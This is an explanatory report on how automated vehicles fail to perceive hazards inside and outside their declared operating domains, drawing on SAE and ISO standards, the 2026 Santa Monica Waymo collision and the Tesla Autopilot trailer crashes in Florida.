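# Long-tail perception failures of automated vehicles inside their declared operating domains

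## Operating domains and how an automated vehicle perceives the road

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which a computer does some or all of the driving. Software uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) to work out what objects are on the road and where those objects are going. Other software steers, accelerates and brakes. No vehicle in service can do this everywhere. Developers design each system for a particular set of roads, speeds, weather and light conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD), or operating domain for short.

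Perception fails when the software misses an object, misidentifies it or misjudges its motion. This can happen outside the vehicle's operating domain, in conditions its developer had ruled out, or inside the domain, when the road and weather are within its limits but the vehicle meets something the design did not cover. Telling the two cases apart requires a separate test, which first requires some understanding of what a domain contains and how a vehicle gets from sensor data to a decision to brake.

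### What an operating domain contains

The usual definition comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard better known as J3016. It defines the domain as the operating conditions for which the makers specifically designed a driving system, "including, but not limited to, environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions", together with any traffic or road features that must be present or absent. One of its examples is a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at speeds up to 25 mph.

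A system has a single operating domain, however many variables define it, and it operates as designed only when every variable is within its limits. If the domain excludes fog, a car in fog is outside it even on a permitted motorway at a permitted speed.

Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka reviewed more than 50 sources for the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and sorted operating conditions into six kinds in *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios* (2018).

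| Kind of condition | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical infrastructure | Road types, surfaces, edges and geometry | Divided highways, gravel, temporary lane markings, blind corners |
| Operational constraints | Speed limits and traffic | Rush-hour queues, a closed road |
| Objects | Signs, road users and obstacles | Stop signs, emergency vehicles, horse-drawn carriages, shopping carts, pieces of tyre |
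| Environmental conditions | Weather, wet or icy roads, airborne particles, light | Heavy rain, standing water, smoke, sun from the front |
| Connectivity | Links to other vehicles, to infrastructure and to remote staff | Traffic-light timing messages, a remote operations centre |
| Zones | Areas with a boundary, fixed or changing | A geofenced city centre, school zones, roadworks, tunnels |

They then used the list as a checklist for a hypothetical system that drives in traffic jams. The system may run on divided highways with clear lane markings and speed limits below 37 mph, and only in heavy traffic with a vehicle ahead to follow and a line of vehicles in the next lane.

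Other conditions are a matter of degree. One developer's system may handle only light rain, while a competitor's handles heavy rain too. The boundary of the domain is also less clear when a required condition lapses briefly. In another of SAE International's examples, a system that requires visible lane lines crosses a short stretch where they have faded by relying on its map or on the car in front. This does not necessarily count as leaving the domain. The driving system determines when the change is serious enough to act on, so the boundary depends partly on how the software interprets the conditions.

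The objects row is the difficult one because a developer can restrict a vehicle to one city and to dry days, but cannot control which objects appear on the road there, such as cargo that has fallen off a lorry.

Developers set their own domains, and SAE International notes that they may do so for business as well as technical reasons. An international standard, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, sets a common format for describing a domain. The declared domain is what a developer had stated before a given event, in an owner's manual, a permit application or a similar document. California's draft rules, as quoted by Thorn and colleagues, would have required manufacturers to name the domain in their application and certify that the vehicle could not drive itself outside it. But public declarations often lack detail. Thorn and colleagues found explicit and complete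 information hard to get in such a competitive field, and they filled the gaps with promotional videos, anecdotal reports and engineering judgement.

### Who must act when the domain ends

SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5 based on how a human and a system divide the work. The levels do not rank the technology. The most relevant levels here are Level 2, which includes Tesla's Autopilot, and Level 4, which includes Waymo's driverless taxis.

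A Level 2 system steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises at all times. SAE International states that such a system cannot recognise or respond to some events, which the driver must handle. The driver also judges when it is appropriate to switch the system on. If the operating domain covers only motorways and the road changes from a motorway to a street with junctions, the driver has to notice and take over.

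At Level 4 the system does the whole driving task, and anyone on board is a passenger who may be asleep. When the vehicle is about to leave its domain, or when a component fails, the system must bring it to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle may pull on to the shoulder or drive back to its depot. It may also stop in its lane, which satisfies the definition even though a stopped car in a live lane is itself a hazard. At Level 3 the system also drives, but near the edge of its domain it prompts a human to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the human responds.

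SAE International expects Level 3 and Level 4 systems to monitor their own domains and prevent operation outside them, but it does not expect this of Level 2 systems. A vehicle's enforced domain is defined by the declared limits that the vehicle actually enforces. In a Level 2 car, it can be much less restrictive than the domain described in the manual. Level 5 has no domain limits, and no Level 5 vehicles exist yet.

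The levels depend on what the developer intends, regardless of what happens on a particular day. A prototype taxi with an employee behind the wheel is a Level 4 vehicle if its developer means it to drive alone eventually, and a person using a Level 2 system is still the driver even after they stop watching the road. The standard is voluntary and imposes no requirements. Under guidance from the University of York, a developer should demonstrate that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state or hands over to a human. Detecting that change is also a hard perception problem.

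### From sensor to brake

Engineers call noticing things and reacting to them "object and event detection and response" (OEDR), here shortened to detection and response. For example, a car travelling at 18 metres per second (about 40 mph) comes up behind a cyclist 60 metres ahead who is riding the same way at 5 metres per second.

In the first stage, *sensing*, the camera records an image, the lidar returns a cloud of points, each with a position, and the radar returns a few echoes. This data is not yet grouped into objects. In *detection*, the software groups the pixels, points and echoes that seem to belong to one object, separates them from the background, such as the road or a hedge, and usually draws a box around them. In *classification*, it labels the box. The label matters later because it helps the software predict how the object will move. A cyclist, for example, may swerve around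 a pothole.

*Tracking* links the boxes from one frame to the next. Suppose the gap to the cyclist shrinks from 60 metres to 53.5 metres in half a second. The car is closing at 13 metres per second, and since its own speed is 18, the cyclist must be moving at 5. This calculation relies on the object's tracking history, which is the record of its past positions. To build that history, the software has to match the box in the new frame with the right box in the old one. If the match fails, the history starts over, and so does any speed estimate that depends on it.

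*Path prediction* extends the track into the future, often as several possible paths, such as straight on along the kerb or out into the lane to pass a parked van. *Motion planning* then chooses a path and a speed for the car, which could move over and pass or slow down and follow.

If it follows, *braking* comes last. To match the cyclist's speed at a comfortable deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, the car needs 13² ÷ (2 × 3), or about 28 metres of gap. The other 32 metres of gap close in about two and a half seconds, which is the time available for the earlier steps. If the software recognises the cyclist only after three and a half seconds, 14.5 metres remain and the car has to brake about twice as hard.

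Each step uses the output of earlier steps, so an object that detection misses gets no label, track or predicted path, and the planner proceeds as if the object were not there. Many cars also have automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when it calculates that a collision is imminent. SAE International excludes it from the levels of driving automation because it acts only for a moment, but in a Level 2 car it may be the last protection if both the driver and the driving system miss something.

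### What cameras, lidar and radar measure

Only cameras record colour, and their resolution lets software read a sign or pick out a brake light. But a single image does not measure distance directly, so software has to estimate it. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), a review of ways to combine sensors, notes that night and direct sun degrade the image.

Lidar measures distance directly and produces a precise three-dimensional map of nearby surfaces. Fog, rain, snow and dust scatter and weaken the laser light, so the map has fewer points and more false ones. Glass is a problem in any weather because lidar depends on light reflecting back to the sensor.

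Radar uses longer wavelengths, so it works much better in rain and fog. It also measures speed directly from the Doppler shift (the change in frequency of an echo from a moving object), a strength that *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) stresses. However, its resolution is too coarse to tell kinds of obstacle apart reliably at long range, and while metal returns a strong echo, wood and glass can be almost invisible, according to *3D Human Pose and Shape Estimation from LiDAR Point Clouds* (2025). Many radars also don't measure height, though newer "4D" radars do.

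Since the weaknesses differ, most developers of driverless vehicles use all three sensors and combine the data into one estimate of what is present, a step called sensor fusion. Combining sensors does not always improve detection. *RAF* (2026) compared fusion methods by average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding real objects and penalises false detections. In bad weather, adding lidar to one camera-and-radar method raised the score from 41.5 to 66.4, so lidar still helped in conditions that weaken it. Adding a camera to methods that used lidar and radar helped consistently in normal weather but had mixed results in bad weather. For one such method, scores for three-dimensional boxes fell in five of seven weather conditions, apparently because rain or snow obscuring the camera image acted as noise.

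The limits of an operating domain therefore depend partly on the vehicle's sensors. Dust, for example, hinders cameras more than radar, so a vehicle that relies on cameras needs a narrower domain in dusty places.

### Learned software and the long tail

Developers usually train a neural network to detect and classify objects, using large numbers of images and point clouds in which people have labeled the cars, pedestrians and cyclists. The network learns the patterns that go with each label. *All You Need for Object Detection* (Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 700 articles, describes how researchers have extended such networks to track objects and predict their next positions. Fusion may use a trained network or an older statistical filter. Motion planning methods vary more. Some developers write rules, others train a network on recorded driving, and many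 combine the two.

A network learns common situations best and has more difficulty with the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. The name comes from a graph that ranks situations by frequency, where a few everyday ones form a tall head and the rest form a long, low tail. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of odd event and each happens once in 10 million miles. A driver could go a lifetime without meeting any particular one, but a fleet that covers a million miles a week will meet an odd event of some kind about 100 times a week. Training data has the same distribution, and Haeri Boroujeni and colleagues note that it rarely captures critical events such as near-collisions or pedestrians crossing in low light. Developers can add artificial examples, but what a network learns from them does not always carry over to real roads.

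Long-tail cases also occur inside an operating domain. SAE International's examples include a Level 4 vehicle that meets unannounced roadworks within its domain and cannot find a way round, and another that stops for an object that looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the second vehicle's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the vehicle to proceed. In both examples the vehicle detects that it needs help, but mislabelling an object with high confidence would not prompt it to request any.

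### The NTSB and NHTSA

Two US federal bodies produce much of the public evidence on these failures. One is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates crashes, determines their probable cause and makes recommendations, which it cannot compel anyone to follow. In a letter explaining its role, the NTSB writes that it does not regulate the motor vehicle industry and has no authority to enforce regulations.

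NHTSA has that power. It sets and enforces vehicle safety standards, investigates possible defects and oversees recalls. It does not approve vehicles before manufacture, so it often starts investigating a driving system's defects after the system is on the road. Recalls of automated vehicles are often software updates, so the vehicles may not need to return to a garage.

NTSB recommendations to the regulator, NHTSA, can stay open for years. NHTSA's list of open recommendations has entries dated from February 1999 to January 2024. In one from September 2017, the NTSB asked NHTSA to define a method for verifying that makers of Level 2 vehicles build in system safeguards. In another, from March 2020, it asked NHTSA to determine whether the operating limitations of Tesla's Autopilot pose an unreasonable risk to safety.

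## Telling a domain violation from a new situation inside the domain

When an automated vehicle fails to detect something on the road and hits it, it helps to ask whether every condition the developer had declared before the event held at the time, and whether the developer had foreseen this kind of situation. One answer does not settle the other, because developers can foresee a hazard and still let the vehicle drive where it occurs, and a vehicle can leave its domain without meeting anything unusual.

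Suppose a town runs a driverless shuttle whose declared domain is a few mapped streets, at up to 30 mph, in daylight and without fog or snow. It could fail in any of these ways:

| | The developers had foreseen the situation | The developers had not foreseen it |
|---|---|---|
| **Every declared condition held** | *Unhandled known case.* A child runs out from behind a parked van. The designers had planned for this, but the shuttle brakes too late. | *In-domain novelty.* Two men carry a large mirror across the street. The camera picks up a reflection of empty road, and the shuttle keeps going. |
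| **A declared condition did not hold** | *Domain violation.* Fog comes down, the shuttle keeps running, and it hits a parked car that its cameras can no longer make out. | *Domain violation with novelty.* The shuttle keeps running in snow and fails to recognise a skier whom a dog is towing along the road. |

Each failure needs a different remedy. A shuttle that recognised the fog and stopped would not have hit the parked car, even with the same cameras. For the child, the developer has to make the shuttle brake sooner or slow down beside parked vans. The mirror failure is harder to prevent, since nobody had a reason to test for it before the first collision. After that the developer knows about mirrors, so a second collision of the same kind would be an unhandled known case.

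A vehicle can violate its domain and crash without the violation causing the crash. If the shuttle drives one street beyond its map and hits the mirror there, it has violated its domain, but it would have made the same error if the mirror had been one street earlier, inside the map. An investigator therefore has to establish which condition was violated and whether the violation contributed to the error.

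### New to whom

A situation may be new to the training data, to the designers or to every driver. A cargo bike with children in its box may be missing from the training images even if the designers see one every day. Adding images of such bikes may fix that. A situation is new to the designers when none of them thought of it, so they wrote no requirement or test for it. Very little is new to every driver, though a reflection in a mirror might make a careful human hesitate too.

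In the test, a hazard counts as foreseen if the designers foresaw it or if any competent driver would expect it. Without the second condition, an ordinary hazard would count as new whenever the designers overlooked it. For example, the design of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 made no allowance for people crossing away from crosswalks. People cross this way every day, so the situation was not new in this sense.

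### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) draws a similar line in ISO 21448, a safety standard for driving automation from Level 1 to Level 5. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a failed chip or a software fault. But a vehicle can also do harm without a malfunction, for example when it cannot perceive its environment correctly (ISO, 2022). ISO calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency, which may lie in the specification or in the system's performance. A triggering condition is a circumstance that exposes the weakness. For the shuttle, the mirror is a triggering condition, and the weakness is that the software mistakes a reflection for open road.

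*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains that developers who follow the standard on safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) sort scenarios into four classes, by whether they are known or unknown and hazardous or not. A scenario is hazardous if it causes the vehicle to behave hazardously. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), "known" refers to what people know in advance about the scenario's occurrence in operation, so it is close to "foreseen by the designers".

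The two hazardous classes need different evidence. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), developers must evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to prove that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. To show with 95% confidence that a given kind of unknown hazard occurs less than once per million kilometres, a fleet must drive about 3 million kilometres without encountering one. The result holds only for roads and conditions like those in the test.

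None of the four classes corresponds to a domain violation. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) sets out a sequence in which developers define the domain first and then look for triggering conditions. They also have to consider the domain's boundaries and foreseeable misuse. One of ISO's examples of misuse is a Level 2 driver who stops paying attention, so a developer can list that as a known hazard. ISO excludes only deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. A scenario can therefore be known and hazardous inside or outside the domain, and a crash investigator using this standard would still need to check whether the declared conditions held.

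### Where a vehicle may drive and what it must notice there

The declared domain specifies where and when a vehicle may drive, and the vehicle must detect and respond to objects and events there. If a shuttle's domain includes a street with a school, the shuttle must detect children on that street, and failing to detect a child does not put it outside its domain.

Developers have to match a vehicle's perception system to its operating domain. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), which models perception errors under ISO 21448, gives the example of an object detector whose range does not suit the domain. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) needs 75 metres to stop if it brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared. If its detector picks up a stationary car only at 60 metres, the two will collide, even on a permitted road in perfect weather. The paper also notes that a missed object may result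 from a combination of circumstances, such as bad weather and the object's unusual appearance.

Two standards provide checklists for declaring a domain. The British Standards Institution published BSI PAS 1883 in 2020, and ISO 34503 followed in 2023 as part of the international series on test scenarios for automated driving. Both divide conditions into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light), and dynamic elements (the surrounding traffic and the vehicle's own speed). A developer can state how dense the traffic may be, what types of road user it may contain, and whether special vehicles such as ambulances may be present.

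The lists therefore include other road users, but mostly by type and number. A developer can declare that pedestrians will be present, but has no matching catalogue of what pedestrians may do, such as stepping out between two stopped cars or turning back halfway across. Developers describe such behaviour in test scenarios instead. The taxonomy by Thorn and colleagues has a similar limit. So a domain that includes pedestrians includes everything they ordinarily do, unless the developer has said otherwise.

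### Redescribing the domain after a crash

That exception leads to the main objection to the test, which is that anyone can call any failure a violation by describing the domain in enough detail. After a vehicle hits someone in the middle of a block, its developer could say that the domain had never included pedestrians outside crosswalks. SAE International's definition leaves room for this, since a domain may require certain traffic features to be absent. If every collision can be placed outside the domain this way, the test can't distinguish violations from new situations inside the domain.

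The usual reply is that only declarations made before the event count. The shuttle's developer cannot add "no mirrors" to the domain after the mirror collision, and a critic cannot add it to accuse the developer of a violation. This guards against hindsight, but a developer can still write a sweeping exclusion in advance. If a permit application excluded pedestrians away from crosswalks, every collision with one would formally be a domain violation.

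Excluding pedestrians outside crosswalks from the domain would gain a Level 4 developer very little. When a shuttle enters a street, it cannot know whether someone will step off the kerb halfway along. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that a defined domain narrows the hazards a developer has to consider, but concludes that enforcing the domain must itself be part of safety. On that view, the developer must still build a vehicle that notices when a pedestrian appears outside a crosswalk and reaches a safe state in time, which is the task the exclusion was supposed to avoid.

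The argument is weaker for Level 2 cars, where the driver decides when conditions are suitable, and Tesla has claimed that domain limits do not apply to such systems at all. A general warning in an owner's manual that a system may not work in some conditions also gives the driver nothing to check. A declaration should count only if someone could have told whether its condition held before the outcome was known. "No fog" roughly meets that test, but "no situations that the system cannot handle" does not.

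The question about foresight can be manipulated in the same way, by changing how the event is described. Almost any collision with a person was foreseeable if the event is described only as "a pedestrian in the road", but a description that includes the pedestrian's coat and the make of the nearest car won't match any earlier event. A sensible description includes details that affected what the vehicle had to do, such as a van hiding a child until the last second, and leaves out the colour of the coat. People will still disagree about some cases.

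### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo taxi struck a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account, based partly on video from the car and a school security camera. At about 8:30 am the taxi, empty after dropping off a passenger in front of the school, turned left and drove north at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large Chevrolet SUV ahead. The taxi braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries.

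The declared conditions probably held, since the weather was clear, the road was dry, it was daylight, and the taxi had just completed a drop-off around the corner. However, nobody outside Waymo and the agencies can confirm this. NHTSA asked whether the taxi was within its specified operating domain and what caused any exit from it, but the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports that, according to Santa Monica police, the girl entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard. Waymo's public account does not claim that this put the collision outside the operating domain, and children dart across roads near schools at drop-off time often enough that any driver should expect it. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary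 School* reports that federal records showed one earlier case of a Waymo vehicle making contact with a child. Under the test, the collision therefore counts as a familiar kind of event inside the domain.

It may not have been a perception failure either. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also says that, according to Waymo's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB's account supports the initial speed and the braking but gives no speed at impact and does not say when the car detected her.

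If Waymo's figures are right, the main issue is the car's speed before it saw her. Braking distance is proportional to the square of speed. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes as much road as stopping from about 16 mph, since 17² − 6² = 253, and the square root of 253 is 15.9. A car travelling at 15 mph and braking equally hard from the same point would have stopped shortly before reaching her. This is a rough estimate because the figures are approximate.

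The speed limit at the site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. In *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, Newton infers that the taxi was probably going faster than 15 mph inside that zone, but the NTSB has not said so. Newton also says the agency found that the taxi did not behave recklessly, a finding that does not appear in the agency's preliminary account.

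NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the investigation will examine whether the taxi "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby, and how Waymo intends its vehicles to behave in and around school zones. The NTSB is investigating separately and has yet to determine a probable cause. Its page on the crash still carried the preliminary account from March in early September 2026, and neither agency appears to have published a conclusion since. If NHTSA decides that 17 mph was too fast for that street at that hour, the collision will count as an unhandled known case, with the fault in motion planning rather than in sensing or detection.

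## Trailers crossing the road ahead of Tesla's Autopilot

In two fatal crashes in Florida, in 2016 and 2019, Tesla cars running on Autopilot each drove under the side of a trailer at about 70 mph without braking. Autopilot is a Level 2 system with two main features. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a set speed and slows the car behind slower traffic, and Autosteer keeps the car in its lane. Neither feature reacted to the trailers, and neither did the cars' automatic emergency braking, which works whether or not Autopilot is on.

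### Why the side of a trailer went undetected

Tesla built its emergency braking to prevent rear-end collisions, in which a car runs into a slower or stopped vehicle ahead in its lane. The car would brake only if its camera and radar both detected the object. NHTSA's report on the first crash, *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), explains why a trailer crossing the road was a poor target for both sensors.

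The camera's processing chip, made by Mobileye, classified vehicles using a large set of rear-end images. A truck seen from behind is an upright rectangle with lights and wheels near its lower corners, while a trailer seen from the side is a long panel with a gap underneath. The side view did not count as a true target in the chip's data, so the software was likely to recognise a crossing trailer late or not at all.

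Tesla's radar was designed for vehicles moving along the same line as the car. The Doppler shift shows only motion towards or away from the sensor, and a truck crossing at right angles has almost none of its own. The radar therefore measures a closing speed almost equal to the car's own speed, so speed alone cannot distinguish the trailer from a fixed object such as a road sign or a bridge.

Requiring the sensors to agree reduces false alarms, which matter because a car that brakes hard for a bridge may be hit from behind. But it also makes the car miss more real obstacles. If each sensor independently misses one real obstacle in ten, a car that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle will miss one in a hundred, while a car that waits for both will miss almost one in five.

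Other manufacturers' systems had the same problem. An NHTSA-sponsored industry project reported in 2011 that test cars usually recognised a crossing target very late or not at all, because it was in view so briefly. After the 2016 crash, NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers, and none said that its emergency braking was designed for crossing vehicles in any model up to 2016. In the agency's track tests, a Tesla Model S and a Mercedes C300 avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a dummy vehicle that crossed or turned across its path.

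### Williston, 2016

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a 40-year-old man was travelling east in a Model S on US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida. The road has two lanes in each direction and a wide median. An oncoming truck failed to give way and turned left across his lanes towards a side road. The car hit the right side of its trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath. The impact sheared off the car's roof and killed the driver.

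Neither weather nor light explains the failure. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the sky was clear, the road was dry and the sun was high behind the car. The two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. NHTSA reconstructed the crash and found that the truck was in view for at least seven seconds.

The Tesla driver did not react. His last recorded action was to set the cruise control to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and in that time it had detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

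The NTSB found no indication in the car's data that the system had identified the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object. The failure therefore seems to have occurred at detection, before tracking or braking. Investigators could not check this against the camera's view because the images they recovered from the car came from an earlier, unrelated event.

### Delray Beach, 2019

The second crash happened before sunrise on 1 March 2019, in clear, dry weather. A Model 3 was travelling south on US Highway 441 in Delray Beach, Florida, at 69 mph, 14 mph over the limit. A truck left a farm's driveway, slowed at the stop sign without fully stopping, and crossed in front of the car at about 11 mph. The car struck the trailer just behind its midpoint, lost its roof and coasted another 1,680 feet. The car's 50-year-old driver died.

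The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* records that the driver switched on Autopilot's cruise control 12.3 seconds before impact and its Autosteer 9.9 seconds before, when the car was about 1,000 feet from the crash site. The car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds but gave no warning, because at that speed the first warning came only after about 25 seconds.

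More is known about the perception failure in this crash. Tesla told the NTSB that the vision system "did not consistently detect and track the truck" as it crossed. The camera software may therefore have detected the truck intermittently, in which case the failure involved tracking as well as detection. No object from the camera ever matched one from the radar, so sensor fusion had nothing to confirm. Tesla added that the car's emergency braking was not designed to handle crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speed.

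Even with a working detector, the car would have had little time to stop if the system reacted only once the truck entered the lane. The truck was 68 feet long, so at 11 mph its front crossed the car's path a little under three seconds before the impact. The car was then roughly 270 feet away and needed about 260 feet to stop with hard braking. To stop comfortably, the system would have had to detect the truck at the side of the road and predict that it would pull out. Human drivers do this routinely, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time.

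### The limits in the manual and in the software

Tesla had published limits on where drivers should use Autopilot. The NTSB took these from the owner's manual:

- Autopilot is for limited-access highways, which vehicles enter and leave by ramps.
- It is for areas with clear lane markings and no cross traffic.
- It is not for city streets where traffic conditions change constantly.
- It is not for winding roads with sharp curves.
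- It is not for bad weather with poor visibility.

Neither Florida road met the first condition, and both had cross traffic. US-27A has junctions and private driveways. US 441 has 34 side roads and driveways within the five miles around the crash site, and guards at the farm estimated that 100 large commercial vehicles used its entrance every day. The NTSB found that both places were outside Autopilot's operating domain.

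Tesla's software did not enforce the limit on road type. In both cars, a driver could use Autosteer on any road with adequate lane markings, so the enforced domain was much wider than the declared one.

Tesla's software used road type only to set a maximum cruising speed. Before reaching US-27A, the Williston driver had used Autopilot on State Road 24, which has no central divider. According to the NTSB, the car treated that road as "non-preferred" and allowed a cruising speed only 5 mph over the speed limit. It treated US-27A as "preferred" and allowed up to 90 mph. The car therefore had some of the information needed to block Autosteer on unsuitable roads.

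After the Williston crash, Tesla released a software update in September 2016 that shortened the time drivers could keep their hands off the wheel and locked them out of Autosteer for up to an hour after three warnings. The timing of the warnings also began to depend on the type of road. But drivers could still turn Autosteer on wherever the lane markings were good enough, as the man in Delray Beach did.

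The 2016 manual was inconsistent, so it is less clear than the list suggests whether the Williston crash happened outside a declared limit. One warning restricted Autosteer to "highways and limited-access roads". Another passage said it was for freeways and highways "where access is limited by entry and exit ramps". Christopher Hart, an NTSB board member, called the warning ambiguous in a statement attached to the agency's findings, because US-27A is arguably a highway. NHTSA reported a third version from Tesla, that Autosteer was designed for highways with a centre divider and clear lane markings, a description the crash site meets.

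The third version appeared in January 2017, too late to count as a declaration made before the crash. The passage about ramps does count, and anyone could have checked whether US-27A had ramps. Still, the "preferred" label suggests that Tesla's engineers were classifying roads by their dividers, which do not stop a truck from turning across the road.

### Tesla's argument about Level 2

After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to build in safeguards that restrict Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for (H-17-41). It also asked NHTSA for a way to verify that the manufacturers had done so (H-17-38, dated September 2017 on NHTSA's list of open recommendations).

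By January 2020, the other five manufacturers had sent replies that the NTSB considered acceptable, but Tesla had not officially replied. NHTSA had replied that it had no plans for such a method and would act if it found a defect, an answer the NTSB classed as unacceptable.

During the investigation of another fatal crash, in Mountain View, California, in 2018, Tesla told the NTSB that under SAE International's standard, operating domain limits do not apply to Level 2 systems because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". Tesla said drivers could safely use Autopilot on divided and undivided roads as long as they stayed attentive and ready to take control.

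The standard does leave it to the driver to apply the limits, but the driver can do so only if the manufacturer has set some, as Tesla had in its manual.

The practical side of Tesla's argument is stronger. A driver watching the road could have braked for either trailer, and the NTSB listed the truck drivers' failure to give way and the Tesla drivers' inattention first among the causes of both crashes. But the NTSB and earlier researchers had found that people are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely requires them to intervene. In Delray Beach, the car stopped detecting the driver's hands about two seconds after he turned Autosteer on. The NTSB therefore named Tesla's failure to restrict the system's use as a contributing factor in that crash, along with NHTSA's failure to develop a method of checking for such safeguards.

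NHTSA had reached a different conclusion about the same design in January 2017, when it closed its defect inquiry into the Williston crash, PE16-007, without identifying a defect. The inquiry covered 43,781 cars. NHTSA reasoned that no one expected such systems to brake for crossing vehicles, so a car that failed to do so was performing as designed. The agency also examined misuse and judged that Tesla had addressed the unreasonable risks. It added that closing the inquiry was not a finding that no defect existed.

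NHTSA and the NTSB agreed about what the sensors could not do, but differed on whether a manufacturer is at fault for letting the system run on roads where that weakness is dangerous. NHTSA's report is partly consistent with the NTSB's view, since it lists restricting a Level 2 system on unsuitable roads among the things designers should consider.

### A trailer lying across a limited-access highway

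A car that fails to see something while outside its domain did not necessarily fail because it was outside. One way to check is to imagine a similar trailer inside the domain. Suppose a truck has jackknifed on a limited-access highway in clear weather, with every condition in the manual met, and its trailer is blocking the lanes side-on. If the car from Williston would not have braked there either, then being outside its domain does not explain its failure.

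The rule about ramps reduces how often a car meets the side of a trailer, but it probably would not have helped the car recognise one. The camera software would have had the same rear-end images to draw on, and the radar would have measured the same closing speed as for a road sign.

This is less certain because a trailer at rest stays in view throughout the approach, which gives the software far more time than a crossing truck does. NHTSA notes that with cruise control on, the system was also meant to avoid stationary objects in the car's path, and Tesla had added a braking function for such objects by early 2017. The NTSB describes a feature that could brake for an object the camera had detected but could not classify as a vehicle.

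That feature still needed both sensors to detect the object, and the Delray Beach car, a newer model, never achieved a match. But the trailer it hit was moving, so the comparison is imperfect. NHTSA's track tests do not answer the question either, because they used vehicles ahead in the same lane and dummies crossing it, but no stationary trailer seen from the side. The answer is therefore based on how Tesla designed the system.

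If it is right, using Autopilot outside its domain, on roads with cross traffic, exposed the cars to turning trucks, and the sensors' weakness then kept the cars from braking. Enforcing the road limit would have kept Autopilot off at both crash sites, but the weakness would have remained on every road where Autopilot was allowed.

### Later crashes in Warrenton and Key Largo

A similar crash killed someone in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, when a 2023 Model Y travelling at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path on a rural highway. Seven years after the Williston crash, Tesla drivers could still use Autopilot on a road where trucks turned across their lanes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which reviews 956 crashes with alleged Autopilot use, concludes that an attentive driver would have seen the trailer in time. The agency does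 not say what the car's sensors detected, so its account does not show which stage of perception failed or whether the cause was the same as in Florida.

A crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019 led a jury to consider whether Tesla should have kept Autopilot off such roads, although it didn't involve a trailer. George McGee was driving a Model S at about 62 mph, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (2025). He was reaching for his dropped phone when he ran a stop sign at a T intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe; she was killed and he was seriously injured.

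Her estate and Angulo sued. Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, a summary of the case, lists three alleged design defects. Autopilot worked on any road with lane markings, although it was designed only for divided, limited-access highways. Drivers locked out for ignoring warnings could restart it immediately by shifting into park and back. Autopilot also neither warned McGee nor braked for the obstacles ahead.

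In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom let the case go to trial. She held that a reasonable jury could find the design defective because drivers could activate Autopilot on roads it was not designed to handle, including the two-lane street in Key Largo (Marquette University Law School, *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*). She said the warnings in Tesla's manual appeared unambiguous, but the plaintiffs argued that drivers could not easily find them (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla Autopilot Suit Over Fatal Florida Crash Goes to Trial*, 2025).

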